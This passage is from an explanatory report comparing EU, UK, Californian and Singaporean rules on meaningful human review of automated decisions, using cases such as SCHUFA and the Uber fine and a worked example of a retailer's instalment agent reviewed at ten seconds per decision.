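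The EU guidelines also treat Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. According to Rijo, the European Commission later tried to change that reading.

The Court of Justice of the EU extended the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender that then refused a loan. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without protection, because the agency would have been outside Article 22 and the lender might have been unable to explain the score.

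A company that sells credit scores to the retailer may therefore also be subject to Article 22, even if the retailer's staff make the final decision. The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly". Staff who follow a score 99% of the time may depend on it, or they may have reached the same answers without it. The retailer could find out by having them record a provisional decision before they see the score, which also helps against automation bias.

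A second ruling, in February 2025, requires companies to explain to people the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that considers part of the answer a trade secret must put that claim to the authority or the court instead of refusing to answer. A log that records the rule, its version and the facts used would make such an explanation much easier to give.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about its drivers. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. Drivers with blocked accounts lost income. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the fine would be the second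 largest under the GDPR.

Uber has appealed and told Sterling that its policies include human reviews. The Dutch authority accepts that the company has since changed its practices. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the authority's standard is review that is effective and can change the outcome.

The case gives little guidance on how brief a genuine review can be. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". A company whose staff spend ten seconds on each decision could argue that its situation is different, but it would then have to show what they did in that time.

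### The United Kingdom's test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* put the word "meaningful" into the law. Under its replacement for Article 22, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

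The Act generally permits automated decisions but limits them more tightly when they use sensitive data. The company must tell the person about every significant automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Ministers can also decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful human involvement.

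The ICO's draft guidance lists what a reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

These criteria apply to each decision. Spot checks, such as the random sampling that helps the retailer measure its miss rate, can't replace individual review, because the decisions nobody checked had no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect, and the company should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

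Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either. A manager who writes the retailer's policy-as-code can decide in advance that orders over 90 days old get no refund, but writing that rule doesn't involve the manager in a model's later judgements about individual applicants.

The Act sets a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives a person no opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A process in which the reviewer approves everything unread still provides that opportunity, so it could pass this test but fail the general one.

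The Act is binding, but the ICO's criteria are still draft guidance. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reported that final guidance was due in the summer and that a statutory code, which courts would have to take into account, was not expected to take effect until 2027. On 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026), an ICO director, says separate guidance on agents is due in spring 2027. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that companies are inconsistent in how they apply meaningful human involvement.

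### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR's test is who took a decision, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a system while it is in use. Article 14 covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, essential services and policing. The high-risk list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but that entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The retailer's instalment agent would probably be high-risk, but its refund agent probably would not.

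The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that overseers can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and failures
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button

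The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has its own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A retailer that built its own instalment agent would have both sets of duties.

Article 14 of the Act requires that the system enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to show that overseers resist it. This is a weak safeguard if Green is right that training and explicit instructions reduce the bias without removing it.

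The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to one in a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer, although "separately" would mean little if the second simply accepted it.

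None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for the listed uses, such as credit and hiring, were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the postponement partly because the technical standards were delayed. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without one, it has to work out for itself what effective oversight means for its system.

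### American rules and Singapore's framework

California's privacy regulator has issued binding rules on automated decision-making technology, with duties that apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. A business must treat a decision as automated unless a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California also passed a law in September 2026 against dismissals decided by AI alone.

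The state's rule on health insurance is stricter. Under the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other health professional who is competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Former Cigna employees described doctors signing denials without opening the file, which would not meet this requirement.

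Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary, but of the texts compared here it comes closest to describing an approval gate. It recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, whether or not the action is a decision about a person. It also advises organisations to make approval requests easy to understand, train reviewers to recognise common failures, and check regularly that the oversight still works.

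The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a separate document with a similar name, is also non-binding. It sets out research priorities, and its companion report lists human oversight as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

### Authority, competence, information and time

The table compares each text's requirements for reviewers. The GDPR and UK rows combine the law with the regulators' non-binding interpretation of it.

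| Text | Binding? | Authority | Competence | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Can change the decision | Competent to disagree with the system | All relevant data | No minimum |
| UK Act | Yes | Can change the decision | Trained in the system's logic and limits | Data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision applies; no minimum |
| EU AI Act | From December 2027 | Can override or reverse the output | Competent and trained | Enough to interpret the output | No minimum |
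| California, automated decisions | From January 2027 | Can change the decision | Can interpret the output | Output and other relevant information | No minimum |
| California, health insurance | Yes | Only a clinician may refuse care | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | Recommendation, history and circumstances | No minimum |
| Singapore's framework | No | Approves sensitive actions | Trained to spot common failures | Context in a digestible form | No minimum |

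None of the six requires measuring the reviewer's catch rate. The AI Act requires providers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but that figure doesn't cover the person who checks it. Singapore's advice to check the oversight comes closer but doesn't prescribe a measure.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show they had genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions might count as solely automated. The second condition is essential because even a perfect reviewer usually agrees with the agent when few requests are harmful.

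### 500 decisions at ten seconds each

Suppose the retailer's agent processes 500 instalment applications a day, and one reviewer spends ten seconds on each proposed decision before approving it. The day's review takes 83 minutes. The reviewer has completed a training course and can technically reject any proposal.

No law in the table prohibits a ten-second review, and speed alone doesn't prove that the reviewer does nothing. A reviewer can refuse an application without a date of birth in a moment. People in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds per decision and still stopped about 60% of the unrequested actions. But an instalment application can involve income, existing debts and payment history, and nobody can weigh all of that in ten seconds. If the reviewer sees only a score and a recommended answer, the review also fails because they lack the information to judge the application,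 however long it takes.

Under the GDPR, a regulator would therefore have good grounds to treat most of these decisions as solely automated. The retailer would need one of the three exceptions and the safeguards that go with it. If the score came from a credit agency and largely determined the answers, Article 22 could also apply to the agency under the SCHUFA ruling.

The result would be similar in the UK under the ICO's draft criteria, but the retailer could usually keep the automated process if it offered the four safeguards. The reviewer would not meet California's definition because they would not have analysed the relevant information, though the state's rules exempt data already covered by federal financial privacy law.

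From December 2027, a regulator could ask whether the retailer gave the reviewer the "necessary support" that Article 26 of the AI Act requires. This could happen even if the agent had the clear display and working override button that Article 14 requires, because the retailer might have given the reviewer too little time to use them. Under Singapore's framework, the retailer would have a reason to check whether the approvals work, but would face no penalty for not checking.

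A seeded test would help show what the reviewer contributes. If staff caught 54 of 60 planted errors at this speed, the retailer would have some evidence that they were really assessing cases, though the ICO would still expect them to do so in every case. If they caught only six, the training certificate and the override button would do little to show that the review was meaningful.

The retailer could instead have a person review only the refusals. If 100 of the 500 proposals are refusals, one person with a six-hour day could spend more than three and a half minutes on each. The 400 acceptances would then be automated. They might still count as significant, because the general UK definition covers any legal effect, while the police version in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) covers only adverse effects. If they do, the retailer would have to offer the safeguards for acceptances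 too, although few accepted applicants would want to use them.

Another option is to call the whole process automated and have the staff review challenges instead. The 83 minutes now spent on approvals would cover 27 three-minute reviews, which would be enough if about 5% of the 500 applicants contested the result. In the EU, the retailer would still need an exception. In either place, applicants who were wrongly refused but didn't complain would get no review, which was also the weakness of appeals at Cigna.
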